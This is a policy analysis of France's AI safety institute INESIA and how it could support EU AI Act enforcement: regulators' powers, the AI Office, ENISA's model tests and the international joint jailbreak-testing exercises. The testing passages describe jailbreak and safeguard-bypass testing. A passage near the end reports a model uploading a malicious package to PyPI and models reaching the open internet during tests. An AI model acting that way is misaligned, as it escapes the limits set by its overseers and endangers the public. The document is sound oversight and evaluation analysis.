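Outside experts cannot make up for a regulator's shortage of its own, because the regulator still has to frame the questions and judge the answers. The CNIL's seven AI specialists already follow the research, write guidance, support companies and develop audit methods for inspectors. Their head, Félicien Vallet, also helped review the ACPR's fairness paper. The Annex III rules start on the same day for every authority. If the CNIL wants a hiring tool tested in the same month that the ACPR wants help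 with a credit score, someone will have to decide which comes first. INESIA is the obvious place to agree on a rule for ordering such requests.

LNE raises a different concern because it also promotes its facilities to companies as a way to meet the challenges of the AI Act. If a company paid LNE to test a system and the CNIL later asked LNE to examine the same product, finding a serious defect would embarrass both the laboratory and its customer.

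Accreditation standards require laboratories and certifiers to be impartial, and the Act forbids notified bodies from providing consultancy that could compromise their independence. These rules reduce the risk but do not fully cover a laboratory that works for a company and later for its regulator. LNE did not set out a specific safeguard when it announced its role in INESIA. The simplest remedy would be for LNE to disclose any recent paid work for the company under investigation, and for the regulator to send the test elsewhere if there was an overlap. PEReN would often be a suitable alternative, since it works for the state and does not sell tests to the companies concerned.

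## General-purpose models and work with the European AI Office

French authorities will be able to order changes to a recruitment or credit-scoring tool, but not to the general-purpose model underneath it. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on those models, and the AI Office enforces them on its behalf. INESIA could not fine a model's maker even if French law made it a market surveillance authority. It can still supply evidence to the AI Office, provided the Office has a use for it and a way to receive it.

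### What the Commission can demand

An investigation would normally start with a request for documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that providers must keep, records of the safety tests required for models with systemic risk, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may talk to the provider informally first. A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or misleading answers.

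Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate dangers at EU level, even if the documents are complete. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. It does not have to treat the source code as a last resort, whereas national authorities do under Article 74.

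Testers' access to a model affects what they can measure. With an ordinary interface, they can see whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. To measure how much damage the model could do if someone got past the refusals, they usually need a version without safeguards. Only the provider can supply that version, unless it has published the model's weights (the parameters learned in training).

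Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. The provider may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights are already public, because users would keep their copies.

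Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach of the rules, for refusing access to a model, or for ignoring a request under Article 93. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has held these powers since August 2026.

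### A chatbot and a bank's credit tool

The AI omnibus also moved supervision of many AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Article 75 already let the AI Office supervise an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying model. The omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of such systems, with some exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products covered by Annex I, as well as systems used in law enforcement, border control, the courts and financial institutions.

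If a company offers the public a chatbot built on its own model, the AI Office checks whether the chatbot tells users that they are dealing with a machine, and the DGCCRF and Arcom have no authority over it under the Act. If a French start-up builds a similar chatbot on a model it licenses from that company, the AI Office supervises only the model. The French authorities will supervise the chatbot once parliament has given them the power to do so.

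The makers of the largest models also run the most popular chatbots, so the omnibus takes much of the French chatbot caseload away from the DGCCRF and Arcom. This makes their overlapping duties less of a problem and gives the biggest chatbots a supervisor while France has none.

If a bank builds a credit tool on a licensed general-purpose model, the ACPR is the proposed supervisor of the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the bank trained the model itself, the exception for financial institutions would still leave the tool with the national supervisor. INESIA's members can therefore expect more requests for help with banking, police and court systems than with mass-market chatbots.

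INESIA's members could still usefully test chatbots, for example against the ban on "nudification" systems. According to the omnibus's preamble (Parlement européen et Conseil de l'Union européenne, *Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil modifiant les règlements (UE) 2024/1689*, 2026), the ban covers systems intended to produce fake intimate images, as well as systems where such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers have to allow for foreseeable ways of bypassing the safeguards that need no major technical change. Testing the safeguards means trying those methods, in French as well as English, and counting how often they work. PEReN could do this for a chatbot whose maker also built the model, but only the AI Office could order the company to fix it.

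### How French evidence can reach the AI Office

INESIA's most direct route to the AI Office is through the AI Board. The Board's members are states, so INESIA has no seat. France's delegate would come from the DGE, which also co-manages INESIA. The delegate could present the institute's findings when the AI Office consults the Board about an evaluation. The Board can also invite outside experts to discuss a particular subject.

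This route has a weakness when the model is French, because the DGE also promotes French AI companies. Its delegate might hesitate to pass on damaging test results for a model from Mistral AI, the best known of these companies. If INESIA routinely published its results, the delegate would be less able to withhold them.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate. INESIA cannot send an alert itself. An Inria researcher could sit on the panel, but only as an individual who takes no instructions from anyone, so INESIA could contribute best by providing evidence that the panel can check.

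Training compute is a good example of such evidence. For most large language models, a common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the Act's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25, above the threshold. Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, but the number of tokens usually has to come from the company. An outside expert could therefore show that a model has probably crossed the threshold, and the Commission could demand the missing figure under Article 91.

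The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf under Article 92. They must have technical expertise and be independent of AI providers. PEReN would meet the independence requirement more easily than LNE, which sells tests to companies.

National regulators can ask the AI Office for help when they cannot get information about a general-purpose model. For example, the CNIL might be investigating a French start-up's recruitment tool, built on an American model whose provider will not supply information the CNIL needs. Once the CNIL has made all appropriate efforts to get it, Article 75 lets it send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. Under Article 88, the CNIL could also ask the Commission to use its powers over the provider, if this were necessary and proportionate.

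An INESIA member could make such a request much stronger. PEReN could run the same thousand CVs, changing only the first names, through the start-up's product and then through the underlying model on its own. If the bias appeared only in the product, the CNIL could deal with just the start-up. If it appeared in both, there would be good reason to involve the AI Office. But only market surveillance authorities can make these requests, and because of the delay in parliament, France has not yet given any body that status. French testers therefore lack one of the most practical ways of working with Brussels.

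Providers can also bring in outside testers. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories that make models with systemic risk commit to independent external evaluation, with exceptions, for instance when a company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. An INESIA member could do this work and would probably get deeper access than a public interface allows. That member would be a poor choice if the Commission later wanted an independent expert on the same model.

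### ENISA's tests and the problem of access

Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reported on 10 September that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed it. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch. It got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic's announcement in April and following an agreement in principle in June.

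Levy presents the tests as an early use of Article 55, but that article sets out providers' duties, and the right to evaluate a model comes from Article 92. The June agreement also came before the Commission's powers took effect in August. ENISA may well have been working under a voluntary arrangement, encouraged by the prospect of enforcement and by political pressure. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups had asked the Commission to obtain access for the agency. The Commission would not say whether political pressure had made a difference.

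French politicians shared this concern. In *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, a question to the economy minister, the deputy Lemoine said that Anthropic had limited Mythos to about forty chosen organisations, nearly all of them American. The Act's rules on general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the EU market, so the Commission's legal authority over a model that nobody in Europe can buy or use is uncertain.

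Governments are now competing to test new AI models first. Saillofest (2026) reported in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* that the White House had asked some American laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to let the US government test new frontier models before they shared them with independent evaluators. The request as reported concerns the order of testing, although the headline describes a refusal. It could still seriously hinder other evaluators, since an evaluator that receives a model days before launch has little time to find a serious flaw and no time to see it fixed. The request affects even the UK's AI Security Institute, which Saillofest calls the reference in the field.

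INESIA has a weaker legal position than the AI Office because it has no right of access to any model. It can download open models, pay for ordinary access to closed ones, or persuade a company to give it more. The Paris meeting of 9 November 2026 should help it persuade companies by giving it a statement of support to cite, but they can still refuse. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among those present, along with the leaders of eight countries and the US Treasury Secretary. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Macron said that the participants supported independent public assessments of advanced models and faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents.

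Testers also need a secure environment. Levy reports that, during badly configured tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and that four Anthropic models reached the open internet. A national institute that obtained a similar model would need a sealed network and staff to monitor the test, both of which cost far more than a chatbot subscription.

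### The international joint tests and INESIA's first publications

France has done its best-documented work on evaluating general-purpose models through the international network of AI institutes, which compares test methods across countries. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024, before INESIA existed. France and the European Commission both took part in the next two.

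The second exercise, in February 2025, covered two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Singapore led it, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom also taking part. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts tested privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Another language model and human reviewers both graded the answers.

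The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader compared with human reviewers both varied with the language and the type of harm. The network's report therefore recommended culturally adapted translations, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks of the prompts given to the automated grader. These lessons are useful for French testers. For instance, a literal translation of an American tax fraud prompt may name a form that doesn't exist in France, and the model's answer would then be weak evidence of its safety there.

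In 2025 the same nine participants tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used open and closed models and took their tasks from public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests well, and put less weight on the scores. The exercise is good evidence that France belongs to a group of competent testers, but the AI Office could not use it to determine whether a particular model complies with the Act.

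INESIA has moved more slowly under its own name. The SGDSN cited the institute's first roadmap alongside the national space and cybersecurity strategies at a hearing before the Assemblée nationale's defence committee. INESIA then released its first publications on 7 December 2026, four months after the Commission's powers took effect. Boursorama presented them as part of France's attempt to have influence in AI safety while it trails far behind the United States and China in building models.

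### Where a French test adds something

There is a good case against testing in every country, because if 27 national institutes asked for early access to the same model, providers would spend time answering similar questions. Under the omnibus's preamble, the Commission and national authorities should prevent overlaps and inconsistent interpretations when they enforce sectoral and national laws. That passage is about enforcement, but the same concern applies to testing.

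Repeating a test is not always wasteful, though. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.999^*n*

With 1,500 attempts, the AI Office would have about a 78% chance of catching the flaw. If INESIA ran another 1,500 and the two pooled their results, the chance would rise to about 95%. Pooling works only if both teams define failure the same way and share their data. If they used different methods and reported separately, the AI Office would have to work out why their results differed.

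Testing models with French prompts is the clearest case for national work. The joint tests found that safeguards vary by language, and French testers know which scams, laws and public services matter in France. The EU has 24 official languages, and the AI Office is unlikely to examine each one closely.

Cybersecurity is another good case because the AI Office tests a model to see whether its provider complies with the Act, while ANSSI needs to know what an attacker could do with that model to a French hospital or electricity company. National security falls outside the Act. Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity hub, expects AI to change defence quickly by detecting software flaws at scale, automating tests of attack paths and speeding up repairs. ANSSI would need to follow these changes even if the AI Office tested every model perfectly.

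General tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding are much harder to justify at national level. Developers and independent evaluators already run many of them, and repeating them in France would occupy staff whom the CNIL and the ACPR will need for high-risk systems from December 2027. INESIA would do better to agree with the AI Office in advance on who tests what, and to use the same format for results. The Board, where France has a seat, is a suitable place to propose this, and both sides already have some practice from the joint exercises.
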